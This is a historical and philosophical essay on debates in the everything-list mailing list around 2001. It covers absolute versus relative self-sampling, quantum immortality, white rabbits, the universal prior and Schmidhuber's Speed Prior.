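# The everything-list in 2001: absolute versus relative self-sampling, and the universal prior

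## The mailing list and the terms of its dispute

The everything-list is an internet mailing list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, founded it in January 1998, and its members wanted to learn whether the idea has any checkable consequences. This was difficult largely because, if all possible universes and their observers exist, someone who wants to know what to expect has to decide which universe, observer and moment of experience are likely to be theirs. Members disagreed about the rule for deciding this, and by 2001 they had been disagreeing for about two years.

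### Founding and members

The everything-list grew out of a conversation on the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. In a post there on 15 January 1998, *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, Dai (1998) compared two recent papers. In one, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically. In the other, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a short program that computes every computable universe. Dai found their ideas similar and complementary, though neither man had cited the other.

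Less than four hours later, Dai (1998) invited people to a new list in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, which suggested five topics. He asked what the set of all possible universes is, and what prior or posterior distribution a person should put on the universe they are in (how likely each candidate is before and after looking at the evidence). He also asked why people believe that the future is more random than the past, and whether someone who had observed nothing yet should expect a universe with many observers, perhaps infinitely many. The last topic was how to predict the future and "postdict" the past in practice. As a basis for discussion, he named Tegmark's paper, Schmidhuber's paper and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the Doomsday argument, in which a person's early place in the order of human births counts as evidence that not many more humans will follow. From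 its first day, the list was therefore concerned with both how to weigh universes and how to reason about one's own place among observers.

Dai came to both from cryptography. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* includes his code library Crypto++ and b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that the bitcoin white paper later cited. Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP, was already discussing possible universes with Dai before the list existed. Russell Standish directed a high-performance computing unit at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Jacques Mallah, the bluntest writer of the group, was a physics-minded graduate student who signed his messages "Graduate Student / Many Worlder / Devil's Advocate". Bruno Marchal, a Belgian logician, worked from a hypothesis he called comp, which holds that we are machines and that a suitable computation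 would therefore preserve our experience. Bostrom posted now and then, and admitted to following the list "not very closely" in a message that Mallah (2000) quoted in *RE: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*.

In *Quantum Theory of Immortality* (November 1998), another list member, James Higgo, asked for comments on a research proposal. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so some branch always contains a survivor. Believers in quantum immortality conclude that a person should always expect to experience surviving. Members argued about that conclusion for years, and much of their dispute over sampling rules was about it.

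### White rabbits and the need for a measure

The claim that everything exists gives no reason by itself to expect one thing over another, because it rules nothing out. Suppose a string of bits records the history of a universe whose laws of physics have held up to now. The next 100 bits can take 2^100 values, roughly 10^30, and if everything exists, each of these continuations exists. Only a tiny share of them follow the old laws. Someone who counted every continuation equally would have to expect the laws to collapse within moments, contrary to what we observe.

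Members used the term "white rabbit" for a world that is like ours until its laws suddenly break down, and their examples often involved flying rabbits. Alastair Malcolm (1999), in *Re: White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, considered only two versions of the hypothesis philosophically well grounded, Tegmark's and his own, and thought both "stand or fall" by their answer to the white rabbit problem.

What one needs is a measure: a weight for each universe, or for each moment of experience, that plays the part of a probability. The candidate that came up most often was the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff had devised in the 1960s as a general starting point for prediction. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The prior of a string x is the chance that the computer outputs x:

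m(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that output x

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the weight 2^-|p| is the chance that the coin tosses produce that program. The chance is 1 in 1,024 (2^-10) for a particular 10-bit program and 1 in 1,048,576 (2^-20) for a particular 20-bit program. A string whose shortest program has 10 bits therefore gets about a thousand (2^10) times the weight of a string whose shortest program has 20 bits. The factor is approximate because longer programs for the same strings add to both sums. If the strings describe universes, one with simple laws gets far more weight than one that needs a long list of special instructions.

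Standish (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, reached the same preference without relying on computers. He supposed that every world is an infinite string of bits in which only the first n carry information and the rest are "don't care" values. If all infinite strings count equally, the share that begins with any given n bits is 2^-n, so a world that needs fewer bits gets more weight. An observer should then expect simple physical laws and a long evolution leading to conscious beings.

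This makes any single rabbit improbable, since extra bits have to specify it. But there are a great many possible rabbits, and their weights add up. Standish saw this difficulty and, in a passage that Malcolm quoted, imagined a program for our universe with a bug that makes it read on into the "don't care" bits. The buggy universe would have as much weight as the correct one. Standish answered that the stray bits would nearly always appear as noise, which nobody would notice, whereas a flying rabbit requires a long and very particular pattern. Malcolm had earlier feared that rabbits would win anyway, because an endless string has endless places where one could appear. He now thought that they would not, at least if the number of visibly different rabbits is finite, and he wrote that Standish "may just have come up with the solution". This was generous, since neither man worked out the ratio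 of correct programs to buggy ones that still support consciousness, a question Standish himself had raised.

Other members distrusted the method more than the calculations. A measure that favours simplicity gets rid of the rabbits, but someone chose it knowing that it would. One critic, quoted in *Re: White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*, found this "very suspicious" because one can get any answer one likes by picking the right measure. The same complaint can be made about the choice of computer. A participant in *Re: Turing vs math* pointed out that one can build a universal machine on which a flying-rabbit universe has a short program and so outweighs ours. The reply was that such a machine would need millions of internal states to encode the rabbits, whereas the smallest universal machines need only about ten.

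### From observers to observer-moments

Weights on universes are not enough for a prediction, because one universe can contain many observers who see different things. Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) addresses this problem. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) formulates it as the assumption that observers should reason as if each were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, the set they suppose themselves to come from. He had introduced the SSA to the list on 13 April 1999, when he also reported that it seemed to have paradoxical consequences, including backwards causation.

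A month later, Finney (1999), in *Re: QTI, SSI*, found the word "observer" too coarse. Treating oneself as a random sample of observers counts a whole lifetime as one item, and so assumes that the person who wakes up today is the same observer as yesterday. Finney proposed a "Strong Self-Sampling Assumption" that applies to instants of observation, so that a person is a new random sample at each moment. The probability of being one instant then need not equal the probability of being the instant before it. If a machine makes 100 identical copies of someone, Finney reasoned, the instant just after the copying may be much more probable than the instant just before.

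The unit in this version is the observer-moment, one brief moment of a conscious being's experience. The term was in use on the list by 1 June 1999, when Dai (1999), in *Re: practical reasoning and strong SSA*, replied to a message containing it. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom illustrates the rule with Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. Two thirds of his observer-moments occur in Room 1, so at every moment he should give probability 2/3 to being there. The result is the same whether a moment lasts five seconds or five minutes, as long as all moments are equally long.

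The choice of reference class, however, can change the answer even when the evidence is the same. In another of Bostrom's examples, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded one. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. Someone sees that his beard is black. If all observer-moments belong to one class, the moment of knowing one has a black beard is one of two moments on tails, a share of 1/2, and one of four on heads, a share of 1/4. He should therefore give heads a probability of 1/3. If the class contains only moments with exactly his information, the share is 1 on either outcome, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

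The everything-list split over a choice of this kind. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), a person should treat their present observer-moment as a draw from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), a person should treat their next observer-moment as a draw from those that can follow the present one. Some members wrote "self-selection" to mean "self-sampling". A contributor to *Re: normalization* described the RSSA as the probability of observing something, given that one is alive to observe it. Quantum immortality became the test case because of that condition, since under the ASSA nothing guarantees a next moment.

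List members did not all use the terms in the same way. Standish (2000), in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, took the reference class of the ASSA to be all the observer-moments of one individual from birth onward, which is much narrower than all observer-moments. He regarded both rules as cases of the Strong SSA that suit different questions, and he blamed the arguments on badly posed questions. Youness Ayaita, a later member who read through the old messages, also traced the dispute to the reference class and saw no categorical difference between the two rules. In *Re: Many Pasts? Not according to QM...*, Standish (2005) was less conciliatory. He conceded that there can be both an absolute weight for each observer-moment and a relative weight for each step from one moment to the next, but argued that the two rules remain incompatible because a person has to reason as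 though their own moment came from one set of weights or the other.

### From the first sketch to the threads of 2001

The disagreement predates the terms used to describe it. On 14 January 1999, Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, described a computer that runs a conscious program while a second computer only copies the first one's state after every step. He asked whether the copies double the contribution to the measure of conscious experience. On 21 January, in the same thread, he sketched an answer that combines the universal prior with sampling from all observer-moments. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists this message as the first description of what members later called UDASSA. The name took shape only in July 2005, when Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, used that label for his own view. UD stands for the universal distribution, his term for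 the universal prior.

Within a week of the sketch, Finney objected to the picture of himself as a random sample of "observer-instants", because it seemed to imply that his consciousness spent an instant in 1999 and then jumped to a slave in ancient Rome. Dai (1999) replied on 28 January that consciousness neither jumps nor flows forward, and that the flow is an illusion. He added that anyone who wants to keep the illusion has to explain how the flow works, and on one account of it should expect immortality. This exchange already contained most of the later dispute, though nobody had yet named the sides.

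The names came into use over the following summer. Standish mentioned a "relative" SSA in July 1999, and by late August the abbreviations ASSA and RSSA were common enough for Mallah to complain about them. Mallah wrote that he used them only because others insisted, and that the ASSA was a tautology and the RSSA an error. Standish (1999) quoted this message on 31 August in *Re: zombie wives* and replied that the two rules contradict each other and lead to different predictions about quantum immortality.

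Positions had hardened by the next summer. When Bostrom told the list about his doctoral thesis, Mallah replied that there were by now "two long-opposed camps, the ASSA (correct) and RSSA (idiotic)", and regretted that the thesis did not discuss them. Standish quoted the remark on 4 July 2000 and guessed that Bostrom had good reasons for staying out of the debate.

The 2001 threads thus continued earlier discussions. Dai opened "no need for anthropic reasoning" on 15 February and "another anthropic reasoning paradox" on 28 February. In both, he was sceptical of the kind of inference his own 1999 sketch had relied on. In mid-March Jesse Mazer (2001), in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, asked members how they thought one could put a single measure on everything. Michiel de Jong answered on 14 March that there may be no such measure, but that Solomonoff's prior lets people predict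 as if there were one. Dai returned to the question on 20 December in a thread he called "relevance of the real measure".

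## Sampling from all moments or only from those that follow

When Mazer asked in March 2001 for a single measure on everything, Marchal replied that only a relative one is necessary, though it needs a "global" definition. In a message of 15 March, Marchal counted himself, Standish and another member, George Levy, on the relative side, with "(hopefully) some others", and named Mallah as the critic. But Marchal also thought that an absolute universal prior and relative information might interact, and he "basically" agreed with Mallah that ordinary conditioning turns an absolute measure into relative probabilities. He added that one must keep in mind the difference in point of view, whereas Mallah thought there was no such difference.

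### Mallah's case for one absolute measure

Mallah's definition of the ASSA, which Standish quoted in October 1999, has two parts. X and Y are features that an observation can have, such as being Jack or seeing a certain date:

P(X) = measure of observations with X / measure of all observations

P(Y given X) = measure of observations with both X and Y / measure of observations with X

He called the results "effective probabilities". He thought the ASSA was a tautology because the formulas only turn weights into probabilities. Someone who knows X and wonders about Y uses the second line and needs no other rule.

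Death then works like any other loss of measure. In November 1998 Mallah compared a quantum risk of death to killing 50 out of 100 copies of you, and concluded that you have a 50% chance of dying. Finney disagreed about identical copies, because he thought you would still be alive.

Christopher Maloney, another member, tried to show that this way of counting leads to absurd results. In his example, a woman tosses a coin and sees how it lands. If it lands heads, a machine then gives her a 50% chance of dying. Her measure starts at 100. After the toss, 50 units belong to versions of her who remember heads and 50 to versions who remember tails. The machine removes 25 of the heads units, so the share of her measure that belongs to versions who remember heads drops from 1/2 to 25/75, or 1/3. Maloney asked whether she should expect that drop. Mallah answered in August 1999, "Yes, but only if she's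 alive then."

The RSSA gives 1/2 instead. Every moment that can follow seeing heads is one of remembering heads, so that step has probability 1, and the chance of remembering heads stays at 1/2. But if she draws directly from the moments after the machine has run, skipping the step in between, she gets 1/3 again. The result of relative sampling therefore depends on the size of the steps. Standish's version allows only moments adjacent to the present one, which fixes the step size and gives 1/2. If 1,000 women went through the procedure, though, about 750 would survive and only 250 of those would remember heads. A defender of the RSSA has to say that none of the women should use this frequency to set her own expectations, even though anyone betting on them should use it.

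Mallah's formulas relate two features of the same moment, such as what a person remembers and what the clock shows, whereas the RSSA relates two different moments. Weights on single moments do not determine which moment follows which, so the RSSA also needs a rule linking a person's present moment to later ones, which Mallah and Maloney called an identity function. Mallah knew this but thought no fact supported such a rule. He called it meaningless to ask how likely a woman who has seen heads is to remember it later, unless one means only that the same running computation produces both observations. He wrote that we are not aware of past experiences at all and know only what our memory contains now.

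Mallah held the same view in 2001. Mazer had written that a theory of everything could coherently contain both an objective measure on all observer-moments and a probability of having experience B in the future, given experience A now. Mallah answered on 30 August that "You" is "just a matter of definition". Mazer (2001) addressed this answer on 5 September in *Conditional probability & continuity of consciousness*. In Mallah's view, the RSSA is an error because it treats a convention about the word "you" as a fact about what will happen.

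### Standish's case for relative sampling

Standish thought that Mallah's formulas could not tell a person what age to expect for himself. Mallah had imagined himself and Joe Schmoe, two members of the same species whose ages come from the same distribution and who can each see both ages. He argued that he would be as likely to find Joe very old as to find himself very old. Standish replied that Mallah is not independent of himself, so symmetry shows only that Mallah's chance of seeing an old Joe equals Joe's chance of seeing an old Mallah.

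A small example supports him. Suppose each man has an independent 1/2 chance of surviving the year. At the end, both are alive in a quarter of the branches, only Jack in a quarter, only Joe in a quarter, and neither in the remaining quarter. In every branch where Jack observes anything at that date, he finds himself alive, but he finds Joe alive in only half of them. Mallah had removed this difference by stipulating that both men look at both ages, which leaves only the branches where both survive. But the example uses only absolute weights and the condition that Jack is there to look. It gives Jack no reason in January to conclude that he will be alive in December, and the case for quantum immortality depends on that conclusion.

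Standish's other argument concerned the reference class of the ASSA, which he limited to one individual's moments. Mallah's definition divides by the measure of all observations, and in 2005 Mazer again defined the ASSA over all possible observer-moments. People who argued about "the ASSA" in different years were therefore not always arguing about the same rule. The difference matters less for questions about age, because if Jack starts with all observer-moments and conditions on being Jack, he is left with only his own moments, which are Standish's class.

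Standish objected to using even that class for the question of what age one should expect to be. He read Bostrom's rule for observer-moments as putting two moments in the same class only if they are alike in every relevant respect. Age is relevant to a question about age, yet the ASSA treats all the moments of a lifetime as equivalent. "Surely this is wrong," he wrote, though he accepted the ASSA for other questions.

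It is hard to decide how narrow the reference class should be. If a 30-year-old may count only moments at age 30, then being 30 can never be evidence for or against any theory, because it is certain under all of them. Likewise, if Bostrom's black-bearded man uses the narrowest class, he learns nothing about the coin from his beard. That may be right, but Standish's message gives no test for which features are relevant, and without one it is hard to say why age should be exempt from reasoning he allowed elsewhere.

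### How old should a person expect to be?

Suppose a person's measure halves every year because they die in half of the branches. Under the ASSA, their moments at ages 0, 1, 2 and so on have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mean age is 1, and the chance of being 10 or older is 1/2^10 (1 in 1,024). Under the RSSA, someone aged 10 samples only from the moments that can come next, all of which belong to survivors. As long as some branch always contains a survivor, that person should be certain of reaching 11, and eventually 100 and 1,000.

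Other people's deaths are not evidence against quantum immortality. An onlooker who follows 1,024 such people from birth should expect to see one of them reach the age of 10, whichever sampling rule is correct. Believers in it accept this, since their claim is only about what each person should expect in their own case.

Mallah therefore looked for evidence in one's own case and cited the fact of being young. He argued that if people always experience survival, their measure does not shrink with age. Suppose that it stays constant for N years. The mean age is then about N/2, and the share of moments before the age of 100 is 100/N. For N = 1,000,000, that share is 1 in 10,000, and as N grows without limit, so does the mean age. Someone who gives even odds to a life of 100 years and a life of 1,000,000 years, and then finds that they are under 100, should favor the short life by 10,000 to 1.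 The argument has the same structure as the Doomsday argument, with a person's years in place of human births.

Maloney replied that "old" has no fixed meaning, since at 10,000 he would probably still consider himself young. Mallah answered that you can compare your age with other people's. If you were 10,000 and everyone else was under 100, you would have reason to suspect that the rules were different for you, but nobody finds themselves in that position. This seems a good answer, because the ratio of your age to other people's does not depend on what anyone calls old. Maloney's deeper reason for believing in immortality was that his own death is by definition outside his experience. Mallah pointed out that the boundary of a line segment is also outside the segment, so by this reasoning every line segment would go on forever.

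Standish had a better defence. When Mallah said believers held that every observer sees all future moments, Standish protested in August 1999 that nobody had said so. In 2005 he stated the rule more exactly, writing that under the RSSA "only the birth moment is sampled according to an absolute measure". Each later moment follows from the one before, so a person's age is not drawn at random. A life of 1,000,000 years passes through the age of 30 just as a life of 80 years does, so being 30 does not favour either, and the odds between them remain even.

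Standish's rule for births and next moments blocks Mallah's inference, but it does not directly give Bostrom's Mr. Amnesiac, who does not know how long he has been anywhere, the probability that he is in Room 1 now. He could also ask how old he is, and he would then need an absolute draw for age, the quantity that Standish wanted to keep out of such draws. Mallah in effect argues that we should all reason like the amnesiac first and then look at our age. On Standish's position, someone who has never lost track of their age should not do this.

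Another argument for immortality on the list relied on counting futures. According to one message, there are at most as many finite futures as whole numbers, but at least as many infinite ones as real numbers, which is a larger infinity. Finite futures would therefore contribute nothing to the probabilities, and we would be immortal. Mallah objected that this relies on infinitely long programs and brings back the white rabbits, whereas in his view shorter programs dominate. The argument fails unless someone first justifies a measure that gives finite futures no weight, so it cannot settle which measure to use.

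### Mazer's water tanks

In June 2005 Mazer developed his idea of keeping both kinds of probability. He pictured each possible observer-moment as a tank that constantly exchanges water with other tanks. A water molecule stands for an observer. The amount of water in a tank is the absolute probability of that moment, and the flows out of it give the probabilities of what comes next.

If the levels kept changing, the absolute probability of a moment would depend on some clock for the whole multiverse, which Mazer found implausible. He therefore required each tank to receive as much as it loses. Take two tanks as an illustration. In every step A sends 20% of its water to B and keeps the rest, while B sends 10% of its water to A. The levels stay constant if

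P(A) = 0.8 × P(A) + 0.1 × P(B)

P(B) = 0.2 × P(A) + 0.9 × P(B)

Both equations reduce to P(B) = 2 × P(A). Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, P(A) = 1/3 and P(B) = 2/3. Mazer wrote out the same condition for three moments and noted that the absolute probabilities must form an eigenvector of the matrix of conditional probabilities, with eigenvalue 1, which means that the matrix leaves them unchanged. He hoped that this condition, together with some theory of consciousness, would single out one consistent set of absolute and conditional probabilities.

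The model also shows the gap in Mallah's formulas. If A sent 40% and B sent 20%, the levels would again be 1/3 and 2/3, so the levels alone do not determine the flows, although the two-tank flows do determine the levels. Anyone who believes there are real facts about what comes next therefore has to add those facts to the absolute measure or start from them.

Mazer accepted both camps' conclusions about age, that a stream of consciousness never ends and that a typical moment contains no memory of being extremely old. Together these imply what he called "immortality with amnesia". As someone approaches death, their moments might become steadily simpler, then grow more complex again as the moments of a different person who remembers nothing of the earlier life. Or advanced future minds might wipe their memories from time to time to experience a human life, and recover them when it ends.

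The tank levels can stay constant even if water drains away, as long as a tap replaces it. Mazer assumed that no water is ever lost, and inferred that none can enter either, so that streams have no beginnings. Suppose instead that tanks 0, 1, 2 and so on stand for a person's ages. In each step, half of the water in every tank drains away and the other half moves to the next tank, while a tap refills tank 0. The levels settle at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the same shares as in the halving example. Both kinds of probability exist in this model, even though people die in it. The question of quantum immortality is whether there is a drain, and Mazer's balance condition does not settle it.

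Despite the model, Standish still held that the two sampling rules conflict. Mazer answered that one can apply the ASSA to the current moment and the RSSA to the next. Someone who does not know which tank they are in should then give A a 1/3 chance of being their current tank and a 1/3 chance of being their next, while someone who knows they are in A should give B a 20% chance of being next. These answers are consistent because they rest on different information. This leaves only Standish's refusal to apply absolute sampling to the current moment, except at birth. Mazer counted his present age as evidence, which is why he needed the amnesia.

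### Quantum immortality since 2009

Mallah, who had left the list, returned in February 2009 to discuss his new paper against quantum immortality. Standish (2009), in *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*, called the paper disappointing. He complained that it treated the argument from age only briefly, but added that this was just as well, since the argument implies we should be newborn infants.

The charge follows from how Standish assigned measure. In 2000 he had tied the measure of an observer-moment to how much history it contains, so a particular moment at 30 has far less measure than a particular moment at 4. Mallah replied that one has to add up the measures of all the moments at a given age. If a person differentiates into N states, each has on average 1/N of the original measure, so the sum is still the original measure. Only death reduces the total. Stathis Papaioannou, another member, objected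 that the total at age 4 must then still exceed the total at 30, yet we find ourselves adults. Mallah had the better of this exchange, because the difference is small where few people die young. If 95 of every 100 four-year-olds reach 30, the two ages have measures in the ratio 100 to 95, and nobody should be surprised to be 30.

He had less success with an argument about Boltzmann brains, which are brains formed by random fluctuations. Under many-worlds, every arrangement of particles has some slight weight even shortly after the Big Bang, including that of your brain. At that time chaotic brains vastly outnumber brains with orderly experiences like ours. If a person's measure can never change once they exist, the chaotic brains remain the majority forever, and a typical observer is not a product of evolution. Quentin Anciaux replied that this assumes the ASSA. He was right that the argument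 compares the total measure of different kinds of observer, which someone who uses only relative probabilities does not do.

Standish also weakened the claim he was defending. In his 2009 account, quantum immortality implies a "good innings", but not necessarily becoming vastly older than everyone else. After that, a person might sink into senility, be reborn as a different consciousness, enter some afterlife or move into a computer. This makes Mallah's comparison with other people's ages much less damaging, but leaves very little that anyone could check. The two men also disagreed about a remark by Tegmark, who expected his self-awareness to fade until a final "death" like that of an amoeba. Mallah read the remark as an argument against quantum immortality, while Standish thought it described what quantum immortality might be like.

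Mazer thought such discussions often fail because people don't state their philosophy of mind. If there are objective laws connecting brain states to experience, as the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed, there could also be objective probabilities for what a mind experiences next. One could then ask whether a mind is certain to have another moment whenever a suitable brain state exists somewhere, or whether its experience can stop. If there are no such laws, Mallah's answer that "you" is a matter of definition is much harder to reject. The list did not reach agreement. In a September 2019 thread that included Bruno Marchal, one member still maintained that nobody had satisfactorily rebutted Mallah's argument.

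*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent philosophy paper, separates the question of whether someone should expect to survive from the question of whether having survived is evidence for many worlds. Suppose someone who starts with even odds between many worlds and a single world survives a quantum device that kills instantly with 99% probability. If the evidence is that somebody survived, many worlds made this certain and a single world gave it a 1% chance, so the odds become 100 to 1 for many worlds. The philosopher David Papineau objects that the evidence is "I survived", which is no more likely on many worlds than on any other interpretation, so the odds stay even.

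The paper's author compares this with a well-known objection to using a multiverse to explain why the constants of physics permit life. Roger White has pressed the objection, which is that the existence of many other universes does not make this one any more likely to permit life. Anyone who accepts Papineau's reasoning should also accept White's, but Papineau and other opponents of quantum immortality, such as Sean Carroll and David Wallace, have shown sympathy for the multiverse explanation. Papineau's reasoning also depends on a strong notion of personal identity. After an ordinary measurement, "I am on this branch" is informative because I could have found myself on the other one. After an instantly lethal measurement, there is no other branch I could have found myself on, so "I am the survivor" is trivial unless something beyond physical and psychological facts makes a person who they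 are. Many supporters of many-worlds do not want to believe in any such thing.

The argument covers only cases where death comes at the moment of branching, without warning. One example is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. Ageing and illness are different because a person spends a long time on branches where their health is failing. Even if the argument is right about instant death, it doesn't show that anyone should expect to live to 1,000.

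The charge about identity also does not apply to Mallah, who did not believe in lasting selves and objected that the total measure of survivors falls. His position is closer to another option the paper leaves open for opponents who want to avoid extra assumptions about identity and value, which is that there is no objective fact about whether one should expect to survive. Even if there is no such fact, the author prefers the immortalist attitude because its intuitions are easier to live with. That might be a reasonable way to choose an attitude in that case, but it gives Mallah no reason to change his calculation.

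## Whether a universal prior can supply the measure

In March 2001, Mazer asked what measure to put on "everything", worried that the choice would be arbitrary. A theory on which all universes exist does not have to explain why these laws of physics hold and not others. But it needs a measure to make white rabbits improbable, and then, as Mazer put it, one has to ask "why this global measure and not some other?" One of his examples was Tegmark's proposal, under which a person is ten times as likely to be in a mathematical structure with 100 observers as in one with 10. Mazer pointed out that this seems to assume exactly one copy of each structure, and he saw no reason to assume that.

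Mazer could think of four responses. One is to deny that there is a global measure, as he took Higgo to do, but then nobody can say anything about the probability of future events. Another is to give each distinct structure equal weight. A third is to treat the many-worlds theory as a measure on computations, work out its properties and hope that they look elegant enough to justify it. The fourth, which he hoped to achieve, is to find more basic assumptions that only one measure satisfies.

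### De Jong's stand-in and the dominance theorem

De Jong suggested using the universal prior without believing that it is the real measure. He thought this was safe because the prior "approximates any candidate measure within O(1)", meaning up to a constant factor. Mazer replied that a measure that puts all its weight on one string makes predictions nothing like those of the universal prior. De Jong conceded that this was "a big problem". He added that the example belongs to the relevant class of measures only if a program can compute the string, but many strings meet that condition, such as an endless row of zeros.

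The theorem that de Jong had in mind gives a bound in one direction only. Let μ be any measure whose values a program can approximate from below. Then there is a positive number c, which depends on μ but not on x, such that

m(x) ≥ c × μ(x) for every string x

If a k-bit program describes μ, c is roughly 2^-k, because about that share of random programs begin with the description of μ and then produce strings with the probabilities μ gives them. If Mazer's favoured string has a 50-bit program, its weight is at least 2^-50 under the universal prior and 1 under μ, which the theorem allows. Every other string that a program can output has positive weight under the universal prior but zero weight under μ, so the two measures are not within a constant factor of each other.

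Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* had stated this kind of bound correctly in December 2000, saying that his universal measure gives any finite string a higher probability than rival measures do, "save for a constant factor". But de Jong's version was still current on the list in 2005, when Finney described the universal prior as within a constant factor of any other distribution. That is true of two universal priors built on different computers, since each dominates the other, but not of measures in general.

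The one-sided bound is still useful for prediction. A predictor's surprise at a string is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that string. If the data come from μ, someone who predicts with the universal prior is at most about k bits more surprised in total than someone who knew μ from the start. Fifty extra bits hardly matter over a million bits of data. De Jong was therefore right that the prior is a good tool when some unknown computable measure generates what we see. Mazer wanted to know whether such a measure exists and why it is that one, but the theorem's premise is that the data come from such a measure. He compared the prior to renormalization in physics, a technique that helps with calculations but probably won't be the basis of a final theory.

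De Jong agreed a few hours later and changed his answer to "no global measure". He now thought that choosing one measure adds information to a theory that should contain none. He proposed applying "one structure, one vote" to observations instead of universes, since an observation has only two outcomes, yes and no. This brings back the white rabbits, because every continuation of the past then counts equally.

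### Standish's votes and Marchal's dreams

Standish thought a global measure was unnecessary, because the useful question is which universe a given observer is most likely to see. Mazer took Standish's scheme to be "one Turing machine, one vote". Standish corrected this to "one description, one vote", meaning that all strings count equally, but an observer treats many of them as descriptions of the same universe.

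An observer who reads a three-bit string and stops at the first 0 can't distinguish the four strings that begin with 0. If all eight possible strings count equally, the universe those four describe has a weight of 4/8. The two strings that begin with 10 describe another universe, with a weight of 2/8, and 110 and 111 each describe a universe with a weight of 1/8. Universes that take less reading therefore get more weight. If the observer interprets strings as a universal computer does, the result is the universal prior.

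This avoids an arbitrary measure but makes the measure depend on how the observer reads descriptions. Standish accepted that any way of grouping descriptions will do, even one that yields Mazer's one-string measure. He also noted that nearly all patternless strings look equally meaningless to people, whereas a Turing machine distinguishes every one. Mazer objected that the scheme doesn't explain why he is this type of observer and not another, and that it would still need a rule for which observers should use which measure. In a message written before he saw this objection, Standish granted that we may never know the most likely form of consciousness. His approach can support predictions for an observer whose way of reading we already understand, but that is less than Mazer had asked for.

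Marchal objected to Schmidhuber's approach of first weighing universes and then asking which of them contain you. Under comp, any suitable computation preserves your experience, so the same experience can occur in many computations at once, and Marchal concluded that you do not belong to any one of them. A program that runs all possible universes also runs all possible dreams, so a prior on universes that makes flying rabbits rare in the physical world does not necessarily make experiences of them rare. Marchal wanted to derive the right measure from the logic of what a machine can prove about itself. So far he had only the case of probability 1, whose logic he found closely related to quantum logic. Dai had already described a measure on observer-moments that adds up contributions from every program, which would meet part of Marchal's objection.

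### The Speed Prior and the cost of a random bit

In March 2001 de Jong also told Mazer about the Speed Prior, which he called "a very interesting alternative". It comes from the same paper by Schmidhuber and derives weights from the running time of programs as well as their length. Schmidhuber reasoned that whoever computes our universe presumably has limited resources, so universes that take long to compute should be improbable. He postulated that all the universes the most efficient method cannot compute within time t have a combined probability of 1/t.

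Schmidhuber drew unusually specific predictions from it. He put the chance that our universe survives for 2^n times its present age at no more than 2^-n. He also predicted that beta decay and other apparently random events must follow some undiscovered pattern, because a short and fast program generates them.

Dai had attacked the second prediction on 18 December 2000. Most random strings of n bits have no program much shorter than n bits, so a prior based on program length gives each a probability of about 2^-n. The Speed Prior reduces this by roughly the same factor again, because Schmidhuber's method works in phases, discounts phase i by 2^-i, and reaches programs of n bits only around phase n. A random string therefore gets about 2^-2n. Dai thought each new bit of information should reduce the probability by a factor of 2, not 4.

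For n = 20 there are 2^20, or about a million, strings. Their weights add up to 1 if each is 2^-20, but to only 2^-20, or about one in a million, if each is 2^-40. With 40 random bits, the second total falls to about one in a trillion. A pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random, needs no new information for each bit, so extra bits lower its weight only by adding to its running time. Once a universe contains enough apparent randomness, the Speed Prior makes it almost certain that such a generator produced it.

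Schmidhuber had answered that the other priors also give a vanishing probability to any truly random universe. Dai agreed, but pointed out that there are so many such universes that their number cancels out the small probability of each. He compared two program prefixes. Prefix X contains our laws of physics and reads random bits from the rest of the input tape. Prefix Y contains the same laws but treats the rest of the tape as a program for a pseudorandom generator. X should be slightly shorter, since it needs no extra instructions. If it is 5 bits shorter, programs that begin with X have 32 times the total weight under a prior based on length. Under the Speed Prior, programs that begin with Y have more total weight.

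Dai found the consequences absurd, because someone could then in theory compute the entire history of the universe from a single tea leaf. The world might be like that, and Schmidhuber presented it as a prediction, so Dai's objection is not a refutation. But Dai's counting is correct, so choosing between the two priors also means betting on whether quantum events are really random.

### From universes to observer-moments

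Dai's sketch of 21 January 1999 developed an option he had listed on 9 June 1998. In *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) set out four ways to put a measure on "observer-instants". One was to encode each instant as a string and give it the string's universal prior. Another variant replaced the finished strings with the random inputs that produce them, which leads to the same probabilities.

The other two assigned weight to worlds first. If every instant gets the full weight of its world, worlds with enormous numbers of observers get nearly all the weight, so Dai rejected this immediately. Dividing a world's weight equally among its instants avoids the problem, but fails if the world has infinitely many instants. As Dai told Bostrom in April 1999, no probability distribution makes a person equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers. Weighing the instants directly also depends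 less on what counts as an observer.

In January 1999 the immediate problem was what it takes for a physical system to contain a mind. Dai leaned towards basing consciousness on information, because nobody had formally defined when a system runs a given computation. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, objected that nobody had defined when a system contains the right information either. A vat of water has so many molecular collisions that some selection of them matches the firing of a person's neurons. A program that only counts will eventually print every pattern, including an encoding of your present experience.

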